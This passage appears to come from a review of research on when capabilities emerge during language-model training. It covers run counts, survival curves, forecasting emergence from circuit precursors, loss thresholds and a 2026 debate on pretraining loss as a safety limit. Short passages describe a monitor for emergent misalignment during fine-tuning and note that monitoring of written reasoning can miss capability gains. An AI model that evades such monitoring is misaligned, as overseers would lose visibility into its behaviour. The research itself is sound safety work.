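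Even those numbers look too small for comparing two mixtures. A sample of 93 is enough to estimate a single rate near 40% or 60% to within 10 points, but an experimenter needs nearly 400 runs per mixture to have an 80% chance of telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one. Few experimenters can afford to train that many language models, and with fewer runs they can find a threshold only where the success rate changes drastically.

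A graded score can sometimes reduce the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* reports that final success on the task was much easier to measure reliably than whether a seed had acquired the task, a yes-or-no outcome. This advantage largely disappears when outcomes fall into two clusters, because nearly every graded score is then close to one of two values.

### Runs that stop before the event

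Some runs end before the ability appears. Dropping them makes emergence look faster than it is, because it removes the slow runs. Recording them as having emerged at the last step has the same effect. The data show only that the ability would have taken longer to appear than the time observed.

A survival curve uses exactly this information. It estimates the fraction of runs that still lack the ability at each step. Suppose eight runs have a budget of 10,000 steps, five acquire the ability, one crashes at step 4,000, and two reach the end without it:

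| Step | Runs still under observation | What happens | Estimated fraction without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | ability appears in one | 87.5% |
| 3,000 | 7 | ability appears in one | 75% |
| 4,000 | 6 | one run crashes | 75% |
| 5,000 | 5 | ability appears in one | 60% |
| 7,000 | 4 | ability appears in one | 45% |
| 9,000 | 3 | ability appears in one | 30% |
| 10,000 | 2 | both runs stop | 30% |

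Each time a run acquires the ability, the estimated fraction of runs still without it falls by that run's share of the runs still under observation. At step 5,000, for example, one of the five remaining runs acquires it, so the fraction falls from 75% to 75% × 4/5 = 60%. The crashed run counts only until step 4,000. The fraction first drops below 50% at step 7,000, which is the estimated median wait, whereas the median of the five successful runs alone is 5,000.

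This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that whether a run ends early is unrelated to how close it was to acquiring the ability. That assumption holds when a power failure stops the run, but it may not hold when unstable training causes a crash.

Dong checked the method by rerunning unfinished sets of toy runs with twice as many steps. The medians that allowed for unfinished runs matched the longer results exactly in all three cases, while the medians of successful runs alone had been 15% to 19% too low. When fewer than half of the runs succeed, Dong reports the median as undefined. This matters most at low shares of relevant data, where only the fastest runs finish and averaging them would greatly understate the delay a low share causes.

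*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) has a milder form of the problem. It found that doubling the dataset lengthened a plateau from about 1,600 steps to 3,950, and used three seeds per condition to check the variation. But it lists only the conditions in which all three seeds finished within 50,000 steps. Seeds varied substantially even in those conditions, and probably varied more in the ones it leaves out.

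A survival curve can't show whether the 30% of runs that hadn't succeeded by the end of training would ever have done so. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* distinguishes runs that need more steps, runs that have learned the wrong structure, and runs designed so that the ability can't form. Telling the first two apart requires training for longer or examining the model's components.

### Why timing varies more in some experiments

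Among successful runs, the timing of emergence is nearly identical in some studies and varies widely in others. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten grokking setups with five seeds each. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* trained 30 small transformers with the same settings on an artificial language with repeated sequences. The table also includes Dong's runs on the summing task.

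| Experiment | Seeds per setting | Variation in the emergence point |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, induction | 30 | steps 5,650 to 7,400, a factor of 1.31 |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, grokking | 5 | standard deviation typically 8% of the mean, at most 18% |
| Ootani, last digit of a sum | 10 | about 320 to 760 passes through the data, a factor of 2.4 |
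| Dong, easiest summing task | 60 | standard deviation 7% of the mean |
| Dong, hardest summing tasks | 60 | after a minimum wait, almost as variable as a process with no memory |

The range between the earliest and latest run tends to widen as seeds are added, so a factor of 1.31 over 30 seeds indicates even less variation than a direct comparison with 2.4 over ten suggests. Aoyama and colleagues also found little variation in when induction heads start to form, though they used only three seeds per setting.

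Much of the difference comes from the task, since chance affects timing more when the signal in each batch is weak. The setup with the 18% variation was close to the boundary where networks stop grokking, so chance could determine whether a network generalized within its 150,000 steps. Experiments on threshold shares also run near such a boundary, so they need more seeds than experiments at shares well above the threshold.

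Model size affects both whether and when a run learns a capability. In the ten-seed Pythia experiment in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, larger models learned number copying more reliably but still at different times, so a high success rate doesn't mean that runs learn the capability at the same point in training.

The same family of fifty runs looks much more stable in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which released 45 of them. Benchmark accuracy and the phases of training were similar across seeds, apart from two runs with 410 million weights whose loss had spiked. The two findings are compatible because benchmark accuracy averages over many questions, so it is much less exposed to the luck of the seed than a single copying example. *PolyPythias* also compared individual answers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement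 and 1 is perfect agreement, and models with different seeds agreed at only about 0.5 by the end of training. Two models can therefore get the same total while answering different questions correctly. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the makeup of the batches, so the results can't show which matters more.

The more the emergence point varies between runs, the more runs an experiment on timing needs. Suppose a new mixture moves the emergence point by 20%, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift. About four runs per mixture are enough if the standard deviation is 8% of the mean, and about 14 if it is 18%. If the waits are nearly memoryless, the experiment needs several hundred runs per mixture.

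## Forecasting the moment of emergence during a run

Runs with the same recipe can suddenly gain a capability at different steps, so past runs give only a rough estimate of when the next one will. A signal measured during the run might give a better estimate, early enough to act on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, tests this on small transformers and proposes a way to score such forecasts.

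### How to score a forecast

A monitoring program reads measurements from a run during training and may raise one alarm. The alarm comes with an interval of steps in which the ability should appear. Howe scores the forecasts on four quantities:

- The lead time is the emergence point minus the step of the alarm. An alarm after the jump scores zero.
- The coverage is the fraction of runs whose emergence point falls inside the interval.
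- The rank correlation measures whether runs with earlier alarms also jump earlier. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated.
- The false-alarm rate is the fraction of runs that raise an alarm although the ability never appears.

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability cannot form. A run that ended too early is unsuitable, because its alarm might have proved correct with more training. Howe therefore builds blocked runs, either by removing the data that exercise the ability or by using an architecture that can't support it.

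Alarms can have a high rank correlation with the jumps they predict and still come too late to be useful. If three runs jump at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000, and the alarms come at steps 5,990, 6,490 and 6,990, the rank correlation is 1, but each alarm gives only ten steps of notice. Almost any measurement that changes during the jump will rank the runs well, because its change happens at the same time as the jump.

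*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks a model's internal activity during fine-tuning along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. Given one misaligned checkpoint and one safe one at random, the monitor scores the misaligned one higher about 99% of the time. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, its alarm came at or before the checkpoint where the bad behavior passed a set rate. Because that count includes alarms at the same checkpoint, it doesn't show how much notice the monitor gives. The main results therefore show that the monitor can detect misalignment, but not that it can forecast it. It is still useful because reading internal activity requires far fewer resources than grading a model's answers at every checkpoint.

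### Thirty runs with one recipe

Howe's main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. They trained on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and some material repeats within a passage. The distance between repeats varied, so the models could not succeed by copying from a fixed distance. Howe counted copying as having emerged when it lowered the loss on repeated random tokens by at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. A 2-nat drop means the model gives the right token about seven times as much probability.

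The precursor was the previous-token head, which an induction head needs to find its target. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer put at least 10% of its attention on the preceding token. For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on the training loss, choosing its threshold in hindsight so that it would work as well as possible.

| Alarm rule | Rank correlation | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
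| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The two rules rank the runs equally well, but the loss barely changes until the jump has begun, so in the worst case the loss-based rule raised its alarm 25 steps too late. The first faint signs of copying did not predict when the jump would come either (rank correlation −0.03).

Howe used split-conformal prediction to turn the alarm into an interval, setting its width from the errors in 15 of the runs. The interval was centered 975 steps after the alarm and extended 150 steps either way. Emergence fell within it in all 15 of the other runs. With only 15 calibration runs, a 90% interval has to extend as far as the largest error on each side. The coverage guarantee applies only if new runs resemble the calibration runs.

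The 30 emergence points spanned 1,750 steps, so someone who knew only the recipe could have forecast a window of that width before training started. The precursor narrows the window to 300 steps, but only once the jump is about 975 steps away.

### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe then kept the rule fixed and applied it to new runs with different settings. One test used a wider model and less repetition, and the interval covered 10 of 10 runs with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The other used a new artificial language, and the interval covered 9 of 10 runs with a median lead of 988 steps. Each test also included three blocked runs, none of which produced a false alarm. Ten successes out of ten rule out a true coverage below about 74% at 95% confidence, so these results are consistent with the intended 90%, but there are too few runs to confirm it.

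The fixed delay worked partly because neither change had much effect on how fast the model learned. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and jump became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. At that ratio, a gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200, far outside an interval that ends 1,125 steps after the alarm.

The ratio of the two steps changed much less. Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump, so the emergence point was about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe's final rule therefore forecasts a jump between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000:

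- the earliest forecast step is 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550
- the central forecast is 1.19 × 5,000 = 5,950
- the latest forecast step is 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800

In a test at a new learning rate, this rule covered all five runs, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23. That is encouraging, but five runs are too few to rule out a true coverage as low as about 55%. The interval is also wide, spanning 1,250 steps in the example, compared with the 1,750-step range that the original recipe alone would have given. The ratio is most useful when a change of recipe has altered the pace of learning, because the fixed delay gives a much narrower interval for runs with a familiar recipe.

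Nobody has explained why the alarm comes at about 84% of the way. Howe suspects that other things the model could learn compete with copying for the gradient and delay both stages in proportion, but has not tested this directly.

### When the precursor has another use

The original experiment also included 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repetition, and five used one-layer models, which can't form the circuit. None raised an alarm, which rules out an underlying false-alarm rate above about 18%. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

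This was an easy test, though, because a model trained on that language needs only the current token to predict the next one, except where text repeats. Removing the repetition therefore removed the only reason to form the precursor as well.

Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. The precursor gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head had formed because it helped predict the next token from the previous one, and copying never emerged in these runs.

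A combined rule solved the problem by raising an alarm only if the previous-token head had formed and the model also showed a slight ability to copy in the same test. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying could form, it ranked the emergence points in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was safe to use alone, and the slight ability to copy by itself raised premature alarms in two of those ten runs.

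The combined rule works only after the first trace of copying appears, so it can forecast that a weak ability is about to become strong, but not that an absent one is about to emerge. That may be enough for a developer who wants to run more tests, but it doesn't help if even a weak form of the ability is dangerous.

Ordinary text resembles the second language more than the first, since the next word usually depends on several earlier ones. A previous-token head alone is therefore probably an unreliable warning sign in a real language model. *The Kinetics of Training* provides some evidence for this. In the experiments where copying data arrived late, the previous-token head kept strengthening while the model trained on plain text, even as the model lost its ability to form the copying circuit.

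### The timing ratio in Pythia

Dong made a similar forecast for public language models. The alarm is the step at which the best previous-token head reaches a score of 0.5, and the event is the step at which the best induction head reaches the same score. In five Pythia models, the event step was on average 1.241 times the alarm step. Dong fixed that ratio and used it to predict the event step in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured step, and the median error was 5%.

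This result is less impressive because the six models were similar to the ones used for fitting. Five were versions of Pythia trained on the same text with duplicates removed, and the sixth was the 1-billion-weight model. All six had the same batch size and passage length as the models used for fitting. Aoyama and colleagues found that these two settings largely determine when induction heads form, whatever the model's size, which implies that the heads form at nearly the same point in training in every Pythia model.

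Howe's measurements support this. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, from models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, copying was absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints in between. If Dong's six models behave the same way, a forecaster could ignore the precursor and always predict step 716, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. That prediction would be within 25% of any jump between steps 573 and 955, which is most of the gap, and would never be off by more than 40%.

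Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, which predicted the event with an error of 42.5%. Dong treats this as equivalent to guessing, but the constant prediction would have a lower error even in the worst case. A fairer comparison would use the average emergence point of the five fitted models, which might well have been about as accurate as the precursor.

The gap between checkpoints also affects the ratio. Howe reports a previous-token score of about 0.37 and an induction score of 0.02 at step 512, and an induction score of 0.93 at step 1,000. Both scores therefore probably crossed 0.5 between these two checkpoints. Dong estimates when such crossings occur by interpolating on a logarithmic scale. If the previous-token score reached 0.9 by step 1,000, this method would place its crossing near step 603 and the induction score's crossing near step 729, for a ratio of 1.21.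 Models with similar scores at these two checkpoints will have similar ratios, regardless of how their scores changed in between.

Interpolation also creates a practical problem, because dating the precursor this way requires the checkpoint from step 1,000, when the model can already copy. Dong tested the forecast on models not used for fitting, but nobody could have made it before the jump. Another version uses only one attention score from step 512, when the model cannot yet copy. Its median error was 12.8%, and all six predictions again fell within 25%. This result is a better estimate of how well the precursor predicts emergence in advance, though it too must be compared with a constant prediction.

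OLMo-1B is a more informative test because its architecture, training text and tokenizer are different. Its measured ratio was 1.244, almost exactly the Pythia value. A fixed token count taken from Pythia would have predicted the crossing too early, since by Howe's measurements OLMo passes the copying threshold between 8 and 12 billion tokens, while Pythia passes it at about 1 to 2 billion. But this is only one model, and its previous-token score was still 0.43 at 8 billion tokens. If both of Dong's crossings fall between the checkpoints at 8 and 12 billion tokens, the ratio had to lie between 1 and 1.5, so a match to three digits is less surprising than it seems.

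Dong's ratio of 1.241 is close to Howe's 1.19, but the two measure different things:

| | Howe | Dong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A first-layer previous-token head reaches 0.10 | The best previous-token head reaches 0.5 |
| Event | Copying lowers the loss by 2 nats | The best induction head reaches 0.5 |
| Ratio | 1.19 (1.11 to 1.36) | 1.241 |
| Evidence | 80 runs of small models on artificial languages, then 5 new ones | 5 Pythia models, then 6 relatives and OLMo-1B |

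A head reaches 0.10 before it reaches 0.5, so Howe's alarm would come earlier than Dong's in the same run. Applying Dong's alarm level to Howe's runs would lower their ratio and move the two figures further apart, so their similarity is weak evidence for a common law. Howe and Dong do both find that the previous-token head forms first, and Howe finds the same order in seven sets of public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo.

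### Random at the start, predictable later

The findings conflict much less than Dong suggests by presenting these forecasts as a counterexample to two papers that describe emergence as random or unpredictable.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that Pythia models with different seeds learned number copying at widely different steps. That result concerns prediction from the recipe before training, whereas a precursor provides information only available during the run. Howe's 30 runs show how emergence can be hard to predict from the recipe but easier to predict once a precursor appears. Their emergence points were spread over 1,750 steps, but the gap between precursor and jump varied by only 300 steps. Most of the variation came from when the precursor formed, which neither author can forecast.

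Dong and Howe's forecasts also concern a different ability, the formation of induction heads, which appears early and at similar steps in all the Pythia models that Howe examined. Number copying appears much later, and nobody has forecast it from a precursor. The available evidence suggests that Howe's ratio would not transfer to number copying. If a model learned number copying at step 50,000, a ratio of 1.19 would put the alarm near step 42,000, about eight checkpoints earlier. But Baherwani and colleagues compared neighboring checkpoints and found that one head's previous-token pattern and another's copying pattern had both appeared within the same 1,000 steps. An earlier precursor may exist, but those two patterns would give little warning.

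Dong's theory does not explain why forecasts for individual runs should be accurate. It derives the ratio by assuming that a circuit forms by chance and is equally likely to form at every step. The result relates the average wait for the precursor to the average wait for the full circuit, so individual runs could still vary widely. If the gap after Howe's alarm were memoryless with a mean of 975 steps, 90% of runs would have gaps between about 50 and 2,900 steps. The observed gaps were all between 825 and 1,125. Once the precursor exists, the rest of the process seems close to deterministic, at least in these small models. Dong reports that a run that is slow at one stage tends to be slow at the next, with a correlation of 0.89, which would help explain the accuracy of the forecasts.

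The other paper Dong disputes, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues' *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), makes the stronger claim that copying behavior can appear without any warning signal and is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". They studied a single attention head that has to output the previous token, and calculated which attention pattern best fits a given amount of training data while being likely under the random starting weights.

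The calculation gives two competing solutions. One attends evenly to all positions and is best when there is little data. The other attends only to the previous position and improves as data are added. In the main example, the two are equally good at around 300 training sequences. Beyond that point, the best solution switches from the first to the second with no intermediate stage. Networks trained in the ordinary way jumped at nearly the same amount of data.

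The jump depends on softmax, which ordinary transformers use to make each head's attention weights add up to one. With linear attention, which lacks this step, the previous-token pattern emerged gradually. An earlier change, from ignoring the context to attending evenly to all of it, was continuous. In theory, growing fluctuations precede such a change and could serve as a warning.

This result is compatible with the forecasts because Lavie and colleagues study the previous-token head, the same precursor as in Howe's and Dong's work. Even if this head appears without warning, it may well still be useful for predicting the induction head that follows it. The jump also appears across models trained on increasing amounts of data, so it doesn't show what someone could observe from step to step within a run.

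The jump can be predicted even without a warning signal. A formula gives the amount of data at which it should occur, based on the sequence length, the vocabulary and a few training settings. For long sequences of length L, that amount grows roughly as L × (ln L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens would nearly triple it. The formula matched the experiments well, but it applies to one head on one artificial task.

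### Spectral and geometric warning signals

A signal that didn't require knowing the circuit would be useful in far more cases. Several researchers have looked for one in the spectrum of a network's activity, which describes how much the activity varies along each independent direction.

Xu used a spectral measure called the participation ratio. To calculate it for one head, Xu recorded the head's output on 2,000 test sequences, found the fraction p of the total variation along each independent direction, and computed

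PR = exp(−Σ p ln p).

PR is 1 if all the outputs lie along one line and 4 if they vary equally in four directions. In three models with about a billion active weights, every induction head that Xu sampled from the finished model had a raised PR by the checkpoint where it first qualified as one.

"At or before" includes a lead of zero, and Xu tested only ten checkpoints per model, so the lead is hard to determine. The sample also included only heads that had already turned out to be induction heads. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require counting the heads whose PR rose but that never became induction heads. The finished circuit also doesn't reliably show which heads were in the early one. Of all the heads in the induction circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times.

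*From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives spectral warning signals in four settings where networks change abruptly. One signal is modeled on heat capacity, which in physics reflects how strongly a system's energy fluctuates and often rises near a phase change. According to Howe, the paper reports no lead times or false-alarm rates and does not compare its signals with simpler ones. If Lavie and colleagues are right that fluctuations precede only continuous changes, a signal like this could also miss the jumps of ordinary softmax attention.

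Howe's own attempt shows why the missing scores matter. In grokking experiments, a spectral signal that required no knowledge of the task at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On fresh runs, it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter made to some runs, which also affected when those runs generalized.

Another approach uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes experiments on modular arithmetic in which the weights moved mostly along a single direction. Curvature at right angles to that path rose 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalized. Blocking movement at right angles to the path prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did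 not speed it up.

Over 43 runs at very different learning rates, the lead grew as the grokking time to the power 1.27. A network that takes twice as long to grok thus has a lead about 2.4 times as long. A fixed ratio like Howe's for induction heads would only double the lead, so that ratio is probably not a general law of sudden learning.

### Abilities without a known precursor

Researchers can use a precursor to forecast when copying will emerge because they had already worked out the circuit behind it. Dong proposes a way to find precursors for other abilities. The method is to remove attention heads one at a time from a checkpoint saved just after the ability appeared, identify the heads whose removal destroys the ability, and check earlier checkpoints to see which of those heads formed first. It recovered the known circuit in 10 of 11 combinations of ability and model size.

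This method requires a model that has already acquired the ability, so it can't provide a warning the first time the ability emerges. A developer could find the precursor in a small model and watch for it in a larger one, but only if the small model acquires the ability and it develops the same way in both.

One of Dong's results suggests that the delay between a precursor and a skill may not carry over between model sizes. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights learned to match items to labels from examples in the prompt at about step 3,900, roughly five times as late as they formed induction heads. The model with 160 million weights needed about 12,400 steps, and the one with 70 million never learned the skill in 143,000 steps, although it had formed induction heads early on. A forecast that used induction heads as the precursor and a ratio fitted to the larger models would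 have placed the skill at about a third of the actual step for the 160-million model and wrongly predicted that the 70-million model would learn it.

Measuring false-alarm rates is another obstacle because it requires training runs in which the capability is blocked. Removing repetition from an artificial language blocks copying, but it is much harder to identify all the text that helps a model learn multistep reasoning. Developers of the largest models also tend to train only once per recipe, with no blocked run for comparison. Howe recommends building a library of smaller blocked runs, including some in which the precursor forms for another reason. Nobody has shown that a false-alarm rate measured on small models holds for large ones.

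A forecaster's calibration can fail even when the ability it predicts stays the same. In Howe's grokking experiments, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on familiar kinds of runs. When Howe changed how the networks trained, the median warning fell to zero because the signals that had helped prevent false alarms behaved differently. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked as if they were about to generalize. Forecasters therefore need new calibration runs after any substantial change to the training recipe, which may be impractical for the largest models.

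## Checking thresholds claimed for large models

Developers of the largest models rarely know the precursor of an ability and rarely train blocked runs, so a simpler warning sign would be valuable. One candidate is the pretraining loss, which they already record. If an ability always appeared once the loss fell below a certain value, whatever the model's size, developers could use the loss to decide when to start testing for it.

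### One threshold for several model sizes

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) argued for such thresholds. Du and colleagues trained their three main models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on the same curve.

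On eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), all three models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

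This definition also accounts for thresholds in model size. If all models train on the same number of tokens, their loss falls with size roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and N₀ and α are positive constants. An ability that needs a loss below η then appears only in models with more than

N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

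weights. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 100 million and α is 1/3. A loss threshold of 2.2 then means 800 million weights, and a threshold of 2.1 means about 1.6 billion. Because a difference of 0.1 in the loss doubles the required size, small errors in measuring the loss matter a great deal.

The claim that models of different sizes cross the threshold at a loss of 2.2 depends mainly on three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each, and again models with the same loss had similar scores. But these models stayed close to chance on the four tasks that have a threshold, so they provide no evidence about what happens at losses below it. The comparison with Meta's LLaMA models used six tasks other than these four.

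The scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, without a sudden jump like the one in copying. A loss of 2.2 marks only the end of the flat stretch in these runs.

### Why equal losses can hide different abilities

Du and colleagues limit their claim to models with the same training text, tokenizer and architecture, and they warn that losses from different training datasets are not directly comparable.

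The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, for a total loss of 900 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 950 longer tokens, its loss is 0.95, even though the models predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this difference.

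A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, because some text is easier to predict. Code repeats variable names and follows strict rules, so a loss of 0.9 on code cannot be compared directly with a loss of 2.2 on a mixture of English and Chinese web pages.

The training mixture can separate ability from loss even when the tokenizer and the test text stay the same. Suppose the test text is 90% web pages and 10% mathematics, and two models trained on different mixtures:

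| | Loss on web pages | Loss on mathematics | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on little mathematics | 2.18 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Trained on more mathematics | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

The second model assigns almost twice as much probability to the right token in mathematical text, but the average doesn't show this difference. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that low perplexity does not always mean good in-context learning when the training data changes. In Dong's late-data experiments, the loss on held-out text fell smoothly while the model was losing its ability to learn copying.

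A low training loss can also come from memorization. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compared transformers of four sizes on artificial number sequences. The largest one's training error fell below the lowest error an ideal predictor could achieve on new data. Memorization is probably a minor problem for large language models, which see most of their text only a few times, but it is a reason to measure the loss on held-out text.

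### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which equals the average loss, and use it to set shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. It does this before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful outputs.

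The table adds the typical probability that a model gives the right token, e^(−loss), to the figures that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists from Pachocki's post:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | later OpenAI models |
| 0.76 | 47% | original results in mathematics |
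| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further major abilities, which Pachocki expects |

Each figure describes a separate pretrained model, so the table is about differences between models and doesn't show a jump within a training run.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, a developer would take five to six months to lower the loss from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about three years at the slower rate.

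The slower part of the curve is sensitive to how OpenAI counts tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, as in the invented passage above, that would hide about two years of progress at the slower rate of 0.022 a year. The tokenizer change would matter much less after February 2026, when the loss fell by more than that amount in four months.

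The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two other doubts. One is that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely, although OpenAI says it has little held-out data. The other is that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code might improve more than their general ability. This is the mixture problem again, and developers do adjust the amount of code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) lists that amount among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains.

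Evidence from public models suggests that measuring loss on code does not cause serious distortion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous text newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and which one was used barely changed the results. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly, so a single company's codebase is probably a noisier measure than Ivanov's mixtures.

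### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not train a model below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone.

One argument for limiting the loss in particular comes from how OpenAI monitors its models. In his earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki explains that the company relies on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, so this monitoring misses part of the gain.

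Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, answered in December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes:

- The loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning.
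- Developers can change the number through the way they train the model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

For the first objection, Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
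| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rises by 22 points while the loss hardly changes. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

This is strong evidence that loss alone doesn't determine what a finished model can do. It doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who tested pretrained models without reinforcement learning and noted that further training on instructions can improve performance. The table also offers some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long written reasoning of o1 and o3, and whichever of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss scores 10 points higher than the other.

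Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. At the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. Any ability that depends on the overall score would therefore appear at a higher loss each year, and a threshold measured in 2025 would be out of date by 2026.

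Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether this figure applies to the leading closed models. The fit describes a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would have more reason to focus on the stages after pretraining, as Kaplan warns.

Ivanov also gives an extreme example of Kaplan's second objection. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could be as capable as any other model. The example shows that a high loss doesn't guarantee a weak model, though a developer trying to keep a model's loss above a limit would need a less obvious method.

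The same threshold also can't be applied to both companies' figures, because each company tests on its own code. Kaplan says that outsiders can therefore compare only the slopes of the curves. The Rupture Brief reports that his post also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. Kaplan would also track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

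### Which thresholds were predictions

Du and colleagues found the value of 2.2 by looking at their own curves. Pachocki's value of 0.76 also describes a model that OpenAI had already trained and tested. After OpenAI published its figures, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

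Thresholds found after the fact are weak evidence because many other quantities would have produced equally clear ones. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly level for years and then fell quickly in 2026, so almost any ability they first showed later that year would coincide with a low loss, even if reinforcement learning had produced it. Release date or amount of computation would separate the earlier models from the later ones just as well.

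Capability indices provide a partial check. If many abilities besides original mathematics depended on crossing a loss of about 0.76, an index that combines many benchmarks should have risen faster when the loss began falling faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices stayed on their earlier trends. To explain this mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a loss averaged over single tokens doesn't capture. The indices are some evidence against a broad threshold at 0.76, but they could easily fail to show a jump in one specialized ability such as mathematical research.

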